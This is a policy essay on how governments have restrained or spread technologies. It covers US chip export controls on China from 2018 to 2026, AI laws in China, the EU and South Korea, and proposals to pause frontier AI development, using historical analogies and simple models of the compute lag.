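Nuclear weapons are Maas's best evidence, because there is a rough count of the states that tried to build them as well as of those that stopped. He estimates that states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and says that they abandoned most of them. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today. The bomb was clearly feasible, and it was valuable enough for several poor countries to build it.

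As in Sweden, cost played a part here, but these cases still have some value, because governments usually give up a technology for several reasons at once. A fair test is whether the government would have gone ahead if it had weighed only its own gains and losses. Historians can try to answer this for Sweden, where the archives are open, but nobody has done so for most of the 160 cases. Until someone does, the total is weak evidence of how often states restrain themselves.

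Maas doubts that AI resembles the technologies that were successfully restrained. He thinks restraint was easier when a technology needed long development with no profitable use along the way, when a single institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked it, and that AI has these features weakly or not at all. Only one of these conditions, public dislike, favoured the EU's policy on GM crops. The seeds were already profitable and several companies sold them, yet the policy has lasted for more than 25 years.

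## United States chip controls on China, 2018 to 2026

A technology is easier to deny when few countries can supply it. Only a handful of companies can make the chips that run advanced AI, and nearly all of them are in the United States or in places friendly to it. Since 2018 the American government has used this position to limit what China can buy. China now has far less compute than the United States, but its best AI models are only about three months behind the best ones sold to the public.

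### Chips, memory and machines

The controls cover three main kinds of goods:

- *AI chips* supply compute. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of those in demand, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. American rules rate a chip by its *total processing performance* (TPP), a score that combines the speed of its calculations with the length of the numbers it handles.
- *High-bandwidth memory* feeds data to the processor, which would otherwise spend much of its time waiting. It is scarce everywhere, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).
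- *Chipmaking machines* print and etch the circuits. The hardest to replace are extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Each costs over $100 million, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), and one that ASML built for Intel weighs 165 tons.

A government can keep track of a few 165-ton machines from a single maker. Chips are much easier to smuggle because they are small and there are millions of them. When a Chinese company rents chips over the internet, no hardware crosses the border.

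According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the United States also controls foreign goods that use American technology, as it did in the Cold War, under a rule that dates from 1959. Chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea depend on American software and equipment, so the rule covers much of what they sell to China.

### From two companies to a whole industry

The first Trump administration acted against individual companies. It stopped the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE from buying American products because ZTE had violated sanctions on Iran and North Korea. It then cut Huawei, China's largest telecoms company, off from American chip technology to keep Huawei's equipment out of other countries' 5G networks. From 2018 it also pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling an EUV machine to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, which was due to receive its first in 2019.

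On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration extended the controls to the whole industry. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, restricted sales to China of advanced chips, computers that contain them and equipment for making the chips. It also restricted goods for Chinese supercomputers, as BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes. Japan and the Netherlands, the other makers of advanced chipmaking machines, soon adopted similar rules.

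Officials promised "a high fence around a small yard", meaning strict controls on a few technologies, but the controls soon grew. In October 2023 BIS changed the performance limits, because chip companies had worked around the old ones, and required licences for chip exports to 43 more countries to stop Chinese subsidiaries from buying chips there. In December 2024 BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added 24 types of chipmaking equipment and, for the first time, high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies had been buying in huge quantities.

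In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have sorted countries into tiers, required licences for advanced chips worldwide, and controlled the trained parameters of some AI models. The second Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from companies and allies.

### Permitted sales

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to fall within US export limits for China. The Trump administration banned its export there in April 2025 and reversed the decision about three months later (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Lind and Mastanduno report that the United States lifted the ban in exchange for China relaxing its controls on critical minerals.

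In December 2025 President Trump went further and said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much more powerful chip, if the United States received 25 per cent of the proceeds. The government collects its share as a tariff, because the chips come from Taiwan and must pass through the United States on their way to China.

Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, officials consider each application to export such chips instead of presuming that they will refuse it. Exporters must show that the sales won't delay American orders and that they will send China no more than half as many chips as they have shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples of the chips, and the buyers must screen anyone who uses them remotely.

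The United States approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Stan's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026) reported that Nvidia had shipped its first H200s to China by late August but still forecast no data-centre revenue there. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China. In November it stopped shipping them and gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). American scrutiny of Nvidia's sales to China had just increased, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026).

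The Chinese government had also restricted imports of the H200 to reduce China's dependence on American technology. In November, about 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong for its approval, while several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Nvidia's quarterly figure of $2.4 billion can't include most of the chips in Hong Kong, because that would be only $4,000 a chip, far below the market price. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so on paper these chips had already passed the American controls. If the report is right, the Chinese government was keeping more H200s out of China's data centres than the United States was.

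### The rules in December 2026

Chinese companies could also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting time on them in foreign data centres. A new rule made this much harder on 19 November 2026. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule to keep companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions.

Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP of compute. The January rule allowed exports to China of chips rated below 21,000 TPP each, so about 570 chips at that limit would cross the threshold. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or stop.

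The same rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS thinks smugglers may divert chips through these countries. The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model parameters. The law firm Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements in the rule about the legality of earlier rentals open to challenge (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

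| Transaction | American rule in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| H200s or weaker AI chips shipped from the United States to buyers in China | Officials consider each application |
| More powerful AI chips to China | Officials presume refusal |
| Advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries | Officials presume refusal |
| Chips for data centres anywhere that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies | Licence required |
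| High-bandwidth memory and advanced chipmaking machines to China | Licence required |

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which left some doubt about whether advanced chip license requirements applied to the overseas subsidiaries of companies headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that they do.

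### The gap in compute

One of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated this from satellite images and public documents in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a study for the research group Epoch AI. Horinger can power up to 286 megawatts of AI computing equipment. Cottier and Bye expect the site to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028. China has plenty of electricity, so it mainly lacks good chips.

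One pair of sites could be misleading, because China might spread its chips over many smaller data centres, but the chipmakers' output shows a similar gap. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), also from Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. Huawei's chips are slower and it makes fewer of them, and the two disadvantages multiply. For example, making a fifth as many chips, each a fifth as powerful, would produce a gap of that size.

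Neither estimate includes the American chips that Chinese companies have obtained. The research firm SemiAnalysis says more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is over five times the power capacity of Horinger, and Nvidia's chips do more work per watt. The figure comes from SemiAnalysis alone, but even half that amount would make smuggling and other evasion an important source of China's compute.

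Huawei has also evaded the controls. Until 2024, a shell company working with Huawei illegally obtained over 2 million chips from TSMC. The US Commerce Department expected Huawei itself to make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, about a tenth as many.

The controls on machines seem to have worked better. AI Frontiers argues that without them SMIC would have bought many more EUV machines after its first and would probably have become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. The United States did not restrict the machines used to make less advanced chips, and Chinese manufacturers of those chips expanded so much that Western firms cut their investment. This contrast suggests that the controls held back China's advanced chips.

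Advanced chips are harder to make than older ones. Intel and Samsung both have EUV machines and still trail TSMC, so SMIC might not have overtaken either company even without the controls. The controls probably account for a large part of China's shortage of advanced chips, though not all of it.

### Huawei's chips as a substitute

In December 2026 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). Handling live traffic is *inference*, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests. Training a large model is harder to move to new hardware, because thousands of chips must work together for weeks. DeepSeek's statement is therefore good evidence that Huawei can replace Nvidia for some purposes, but weak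 evidence that it can do so for training the best models.

Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its newest Atlas systems link 15,488 chips with optical networking, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). Shilov also reports that Huawei can't make enough AI chips for its Chinese customers and has put off selling them abroad. Huawei's only known foreign deal by mid-2025 was for 3,000 chips in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government retracted the announcement. Nearly all AI data centres outside China use Western chips.

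Huawei also hasn't fully replaced foreign parts in its own products. In 2025 most of the high-bandwidth memory in its AI processors came from abroad, some of it smuggled. ChangXin Memory Technologies, the leading Chinese maker of this memory, can't buy EUV machines either.

### Why the models are so close

Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model on 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind. The true gap may be somewhat larger, because Raschka compared only publicly available models and relied on benchmark scores, which companies can train their models to do well on.

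A large gap in compute can still go with a short delay, because the compute behind the best models grows so fast. Suppose the *effective compute* used to train the best model, meaning the number of calculations multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, grows by a factor $G$ each year. A follower puts a fraction $s$ of the leader's compute into its own best model and uses methods that are $e$ times as efficient. If equal effective compute gives equally good models, the follower is behind by

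$$L = \frac{\ln\left(\frac{1}{s\,e}\right)}{\ln G} \text{ years}$$

For example, if $G = 10$, a follower with 7 per cent of the leader's compute and the same methods is about 14 months behind. But companies also need chips for experiments and customers, so none uses all of them to train one model. If the leader uses a tenth of its compute to train its best model and the follower uses half, $s$ rises from 7 to 35 per cent and the lag falls to five and a half months. If the follower's methods were also 1.6 times as efficient, the lag would fall to three months.

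Nobody has published the figures needed to calculate the real lag this way. Smuggled and rented chips raise $s$. Followers can also raise $e$ easily, because they can read published research and learn from the leader's models, as Lifland and colleagues pointed out. Shortages may also make Chinese engineers more careful with compute. AI Frontiers finds that they have innovated to get around the lack of top chips, and concludes that the controls had not seriously slowed Chinese models by mid-2025. But Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his problem was chip bans, not money.

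A company that puts most of its compute into training has little left to serve users. After releasing its R1 model in early 2025, DeepSeek had to restrict access for outside developers, probably because it lacked the chips to serve them all. A country with 7 per cent of another's compute can run only about 7 per cent as many copies of the same model at once. If Ding is right that countries gain most from using a general technology widely, this limit matters more than a three-month lag in the best model.

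It is not clear that chip shortages limited the use of AI in China. In 2025 media reports suggested that up to 80 per cent of the country's AI chips were idle, partly because state-owned firms ran their data centres badly. By September 2026 Chinese buyers wanted more chips than Huawei could supply, so the shortage probably matters more now.

### Did the controls buy a lead?

Lind and Mastanduno think that the controls will expand, leak and divide the United States from its allies, as CoCom's did. They see three pressures to expand:

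- China deliberately merges its civilian and military industries, so almost any Chinese firm can look like a military supplier.
- American governments use controls to punish conduct that has nothing to do with chips. After a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the Biden administration blacklisted six aerospace firms.
- Politicians gain by accusing one another of weakness towards China.

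A former Biden official told them, "Every day I fought a battle to restrict the size of the yard."

Events since Lind and Mastanduno published in 2025 support only part of their argument. American controls have expanded greatly, from two companies to computers that Chinese firms rent in any country. But the Trump administration has also allowed sales of the H20 and H200 chips, repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and suspended a rule on Chinese companies' affiliates. The government has both tightened and loosened controls, often alongside trade negotiations. Lind and Mastanduno had also warned that controls lose their military purpose when governments trade them for other things.

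They are more convincing about leaks, which they argue matter more now than in the Cold War because Chinese firms can absorb the technology they obtain and Soviet factories often could not. They cite Chris Miller, who says that even the best controls can only "throw sand in the gears", and point to Huawei, which lost access to American software, built its own operating system and came back arguably stronger.

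Huawei's recovery in phones and software is weak evidence of how many AI chips it can make. The case for the controls is strong on AI hardware, since Somala and Bye find that they limit Huawei's most important ways of growing and think it is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030. Assessments of the controls differ partly because they use different measures. AI Frontiers credits the controls with a commanding American lead in AI hardware, while Lind and Mastanduno are more concerned with whether China can build technology good enough to be dangerous. They point out that the Soviet Union trailed the West from the 1970s but remained a threat.

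The three-month gap between American and Chinese models does not measure the effect of the controls, because without them Chinese companies might have been level with American ones, or ahead. Nobody has made a convincing estimate of where they would have been, and the effect could be anywhere from nothing to well over three months.

It is harder to judge whether the controls made China build its own chip industry. The Chinese government turned away H200s while its own companies were short of chips, which suggests it now values independence above extra compute. The ban on the H20 and its quick reversal may have helped persuade it that American supplies could stop at any time. But AI Frontiers argues that Chinese leaders would have invested heavily in SMIC even if it had been able to buy EUV machines. If so, the controls gave China another reason to pursue a policy it already favoured, but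 denied it the best tools for carrying it out.

### Costs to firms and allies

SemiAnalysis tracked $12.58 billion in AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the remote-access rule appeared, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Some of that business may go ahead once operators have licences. SemiAnalysis also thinks Chinese companies may move their training back to China and run finished models abroad.

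Enforcing the controls imposes extra costs on Nvidia. On 30 November it said that smaller cloud companies would have to use a special tool to check who was using its chips and where (Stepansky, 2026, *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*). Three days later senators questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling.

Allies bear much of the burden of the controls because they sell so much to China. American officials have negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to stop Tokyo Electron and ASML engineers from servicing machines in Chinese factories. Both governments already resented the earlier controls. The November 2026 rule adds a grievance in Southeast Asia and Brazil because it exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters or parent companies. A local cloud company in Malaysia may therefore need a licence for chips that an American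 competitor there can import without one.

### Critical minerals

China can retaliate because it has chokepoints of its own. In December 2024, within days of the American rule on memory, it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, except in special cases. Manufacturers use gallium and germanium in specialised chips and optical equipment, and antimony in ammunition. In April 2025 China banned exports of dual-use goods to 16 American organisations, as Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports.

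These measures seem to have worked at least once, if the United States did allow sales of the H20 in return for easier access to minerals. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to a truce at a summit in South Korea in October 2025. The next month China suspended its ban on the three minerals for a year, and the United States suspended for the same period a rule that would have extended its blacklist to the affiliates of listed companies.

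Neither government has given up its controls. On 9 November 2026 China extended its suspension for the 16 organisations by two months. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the American suspension to 10 January 2027. Two weeks later China extended the suspension of its mineral ban only until 27 January 2027, according to People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

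## How governments pace and filter AI at home, 2023 to 2026

Governments have done far less to slow AI at home than the United States has done to keep AI chips out of China. Since 2023 China, the European Union and South Korea have all brought in AI laws, but all three also promote AI use. Most of their rules filter particular services or uses, and nobody has shown that any of them reduced the number of people who use AI. The EU postponed the strictest part of its law six days before it was due to take effect on 2 August 2026.

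### Registration and targets in China

Since August 2023, China has required content generated by AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". Companies must also file a service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, if it could sway public opinion or mobilise people, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). An app that only calls a model already on file registers with a local office instead and must show users the model's name and filing number.

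This is selective adoption based on content, much like Ahmed III's 1727 decision to let Müteferrika print dictionaries and histories but not theology. Foreign brands can pass the filter too. In November 2026 Apple completed the filing for its AI features on iPads and laptops, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

The number of approved services has grown quickly. The counts below come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the regulator's latest notice. The user figures are a state research centre's estimates, reported in Cao's *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users* (2026) and CNR's *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (2026). Subtracting the reported growth in 2025 gives the figures for 2024.

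| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Latest figure for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services filed | 302 | 748 | 1,245 (October) |
| Apps registered | 105 | 435 | 955 (October) |
| Users of generative AI | 249 million | 602 million | over 700 million (June) |

While one agency registers AI services, the rest of the government promotes their use. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the "AI Plus" plan, published in English as *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). The State Council directed ministries and provinces to spread AI through six fields, including industry, consumption and public administration. "Smart terminal devices" and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) are to reach a "penetration rate" of over 70 per cent by 2027 and over 90 per cent by 2030. A follow-up plan for manufacturing will pick 1,000 companies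 as models for others, according to CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*.

Nobody outside the government can check progress towards these targets. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* points out that officials have not said how they will measure penetration. The number of users is not an adequate measure, because someone who asks a chatbot one question a month is a user but may own no smart device and run no agent. The figure for industry is lower, with just over 30 per cent of China's larger manufacturers using AI in June 2026, according to CNR.

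Chinese officials treat much of their rule-making as a way to speed up adoption. The industry ministry has issued nearly 200 key AI standards for "sound and orderly development", according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). The market regulator has led work on 78 international standards, 49 of them for particular uses such as smart cities and factories. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) describes such standards as a way to get AI used on a large scale. The AI Plus plan itself calls for better security assessments, a better filing system and new laws.

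In early November 2026, China's economic planning agency promised faster legislation and safety standards covering AI systems from development to use. The standards are partly a response to concern that AI could escape human control, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of press reports. Officials gave no timetable, so it is too early to tell whether the standards will slow AI development or use.

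### The European Union's moving dates

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. High-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, marking exams or assessing loan applicants, are legal but carry duties. Most other uses carry few or none. Companies that make general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have separate duties.

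The Act applies in stages. In July 2026 the EU changed several dates through what is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026):

| Rules | Original date | Date after the change |
|---|---|---|
| First eight banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties, including fines | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
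| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, exams and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on "nudification" tools and AI-generated child abuse material | Not in the original Act | 2 December 2026 |

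The EU's strongest AI powers are over general-purpose models. Since August the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026).

Officially, the EU postponed the high-risk duties because it had not finished preparing for them. Companies that follow an official "harmonised standard" are presumed to comply with the law. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first one, on quality management, came out only in October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act*. Without standards, each company would have had to work out for itself what the law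 required. The lack of standards delayed the EU's restrictions, whereas standards in China are meant to help AI spread.

The postponement lets companies sell high-risk systems in the meantime without meeting the new duties, the reverse of Acemoglu and Lensman's "regulatory sandbox", in which high-risk sectors wait. A system on sale before December 2027 also stays exempt afterwards unless its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. So a company that sells software for sorting job applications has a reason to release it before December 2027 and avoid significant design changes afterwards.

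The European Parliament approved the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes were more cosmetic than real, so they only gave the EU more time.

The EU tightened the Act in one place, by adding a ban on tools that people use to make realistic sexual images of someone without consent. The ban covers tools made for this purpose and general image generators whose makers have not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Companies remain free to develop image generation itself, so the EU is filtering out a use rather than trying to slow the technology.

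### South Korea buys and builds

South Korea lets its citizens use foreign AI freely while paying for a domestic alternative. About half of its 51 million people used a generative AI app in February 2026, and nearly 23 million of them used ChatGPT, according to market research cited in Asharq Al-Awsat's *South Korea Promises Free Homegrown AI Chatbot This Year* (2026). President Lee Jae Myung has promised that by the end of 2026 every resident will have free, unlimited use of a chatbot that runs on Korean models.

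The government is also paying for the models. It has been running a contest to build a national one, and in October it announced a separate frontier project worth 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion). According to Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, 3.9 trillion won of this is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors and the rest is for training data. That comes to about $290,000 a processor, so the money probably also covers servers, networking and more. The project aims to match the leading Chinese open-weight models. It starts in March 2027, a month after the government expects to choose two finalists in the older contest. Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, reports doubts about how the two efforts will fit together.

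*Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) reports that worries about losing access to foreign models sped up Seoul's plan for its own cybersecurity system to defend critical infrastructure. The worry is reasonable, given that Anthropic suspended two models that year.

South Korea wants the same independence that Meiji Japan wanted, but it relies on subsidies instead of a ban on foreign owners. Koreans can still use ChatGPT, so the domestic models have to be good enough, or at least cheap enough, to win users.

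South Korea's AI Basic Act took full effect in January 2026. It gives extra safety duties to developers of systems trained with more than a set amount of compute, and requires companies to manage risks in ten "high-impact" fields that include energy, healthcare and hiring. Haggard (2026), in *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI*, calls it the first comprehensive AI law fully in force anywhere, but notes that South Korea has yet to build the capacity to evaluate how AI affects hiring, credit and public services. Without that capacity, officials will find it hard to know whether the law is working.

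### Has any rule slowed the use of AI?

There is no good evidence that registration has kept people in China from using AI. About half the population uses it in both China and South Korea, even though South Korea is much richer and people in richer countries usually adopt new technology sooner. If registration were holding China back much, one would expect it to trail. China could still be somewhat behind, because the Korean figure counts people who used an app in a single month, while the Chinese figure is a broader estimate.

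Growth in China slowed in 2026. The country gained about 350 million AI users in 2025 but only around 100 million in the first half of 2026. Registration is an unlikely cause, because the regulator approved about 50 services a month up to October, compared with 37 a month in 2025. The people easiest to reach had probably already joined.

The filter is more likely to do harm by limiting which AI services people can use than by reducing how many people use AI. This harm is hard to judge because the regulator's notices include only the services that passed, not those that it refused or that gave up. The effects of Ottoman restrictions on printing are hard to judge for the same reason.

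The EU's high-risk duties can't have reduced use directly, because they do not apply yet. Companies may have held products back in anticipation, but nobody has measured this. The clearest delay in Europe came from a different law and affected one company's product. Apple launched its AI features in the United States in October 2024 but kept them off iPhones in the EU until the following spring, about five months later, citing the EU's rules on competition in digital markets.

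American officials have also delayed individual models, as when they held up the full release of GPT-5.6. Such delays last only weeks or months, and users can turn to other models in the meantime.

### Proposals to slow the frontier

Campaigners have asked for much more than this. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. The companies kept training and no government stepped in. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

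The AI company employees who signed the July 2026 open letter made a more modest request, asking only for the tools that would make pacing possible.

None of the laws in China, the EU or South Korea limits how capable a model a company may train. The EU and South Korea attach extra duties to models trained with a lot of compute, but a company that meets those duties can train a larger one. The European Commission can keep a model off the EU market, and American officials have delayed releases, but both act on finished models. At the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI that set no limits on development.

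A limit on training compute is the most obvious way to slow development, since officials can count chips, but by itself it would not stop progress. Suppose that the compute used for the best model grows by a factor $g_c$ each year and the efficiency of training methods by a factor $g_e$. If a government freezes compute at its present level, progress continues at a fraction

$$v = \frac{\ln g_e}{\ln(g_c\,g_e)}$$

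of its old speed. If compute grows 3.3-fold a year and efficiency threefold, $v$ is 0.48, so the freeze cuts the speed by about half. To stop progress altogether, the government would have to lower the limit by two thirds every year. After two years the limit would be a ninth of what it was, and many more organisations would own enough chips to break it. So such a limit gets harder to enforce the longer it lasts, unless it also slows research on training methods.

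Foreign competition makes it even harder for one country to pause. If American companies stopped and Chinese companies continued at full speed, the three-month American lead would disappear halfway through the six-month pause the 2023 letter asked for. If Chinese companies slowed to half speed because they had no newer American models to learn from, the lead would last six months. The lead may be longer than three months, since American companies have stronger models they have not released, but a pause of several years would need Chinese agreement.

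### What people take from the historical cases

People who write about AI strategy use the past to support at least three different conclusions.

Matthijs Maas concludes that restraint is possible. The EU's ban on nudification tools fits this view, because the public dislikes them and no government thinks it will fall behind by giving them up. But we can infer little from such restraint about whether a state would give up a more capable general model, which rivals would want.

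South Korea's behaviour supports the view, held by Allan Dafoe among others, that rivalry between states undermines restraint. It spent more on its own models because of a hint that foreign ones might become unavailable. The strongest evidence against this view is that American officials delayed American models while competing with China, though only briefly. An ally's protection can also make restraint easier, as it may have done in Sweden. A country with a firm guarantee of access to American models would have less reason to build its own, but South Korea evidently doesn't think it has such a guarantee.

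If Jeffrey Ding is right that spreading a general-purpose technology matters more than having it first, governments should worry less about having the best model and more about getting AI used in schools, factories and hospitals. China's AI Plus plan and South Korea's free chatbot both fit this advice, though South Korea has hedged by also funding a frontier project.

Ding's view also suggests that a pause on frontier development would harm a country less than those who stress rivalry expect. A country that stopped training larger models but kept spreading the ones it had would still get most of the gains for years. This argument is weaker for AI than for older technologies such as the steam engine, because AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones. If AI speeds up AI research enough, a small lead could grow into a large one, and the older cases would be a poor guide to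 how much a country loses by pausing.

AI researchers have looked to the biologists' pause of 1974–75 as a model. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute held an AI conference at Asilomar, where the biologists had met, and participants agreed on a list of principles. The biologists' main funder issued binding rules after their meeting, but the AI principles had nobody to enforce them.

Some of the analogies, such as the Tokugawa firearms ban in Maas's list, are historically wrong. A government that based its AI policy on the Ottoman printing ban, or on the claim that selective borrowing doomed China, would be relying on accounts that the evidence only partly supports.

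### Where AI differs from earlier technologies

The table lists the four differences that matter most for policy and gives my overall judgement of whether each makes a policy easier or harder than it was with the older technologies.

| How AI differs | Slowing | Filtering | Denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a finished model costs almost nothing | Harder | Harder for open-weight models, easier for services that a company runs itself | Harder |
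| Models change within months | Harder | Harder | Harder |
| Private firms lead | Harder | Easier, while they are few | Harder |
| Training depends on scarce chips | Easier | Little difference | Easier |

Soviet engineers took years to reproduce IBM's computers, but anyone with a fast connection can download an open-weight model within hours. China's State Council encourages companies to release such models, so a country that wanted to stop them spreading would need China's help. Users also don't need a translation department, because the model can explain in Japanese or Turkish how to use it. A company that keeps its models on its own computers can withdraw them from everyone at once, as Anthropic did, whereas a sultan who wanted to ban printing after allowing it would have had to find the presses.

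**Speed of change.** European standards bodies took 41 months to produce their first harmonised standard for the AI Act, and several generations of models came out in that time. Rapid change also weakens pacing. Acemoglu and Lensman's model assumes that each year without a disaster makes the technology look safer, but a safe year with one AI model gives officials less evidence about a much more capable successor. Rapid change also shortens the delay that denial causes. By the formula in the section on chip controls, a follower with 7 per cent of the leader's compute and equally good methods is 29 months behind if effective compute triples each year, but 14 months behind if it grows tenfold each year.

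Private AI companies raise their own money, so a government that wants to slow them has to pass a law, and they can lobby against it. Sweden's parliament, by contrast, could stop a bomb programme because the state was running it, and the NIH could bind American biologists because it funded their research. AI companies also want to sell abroad, as computer makers did in CoCom's time. Filtering AI is easier than slowing it, because a regulator can deal with a few companies instead of millions of users. China's system of filing models first and registering the apps afterwards depends on this.

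Training AI requires rare equipment, chiefly chips, that officials can count, whereas GM seeds and recombinant DNA did not. South Korea and the EU therefore both use compute to decide which models need closer attention. The nearest older case is enriched uranium, which gave the United States some influence over Sweden's reactors. Controlling chips helps most with denying access to AI and does little to filter its uses, because the same processor can run a hospital's software and a nudification app.
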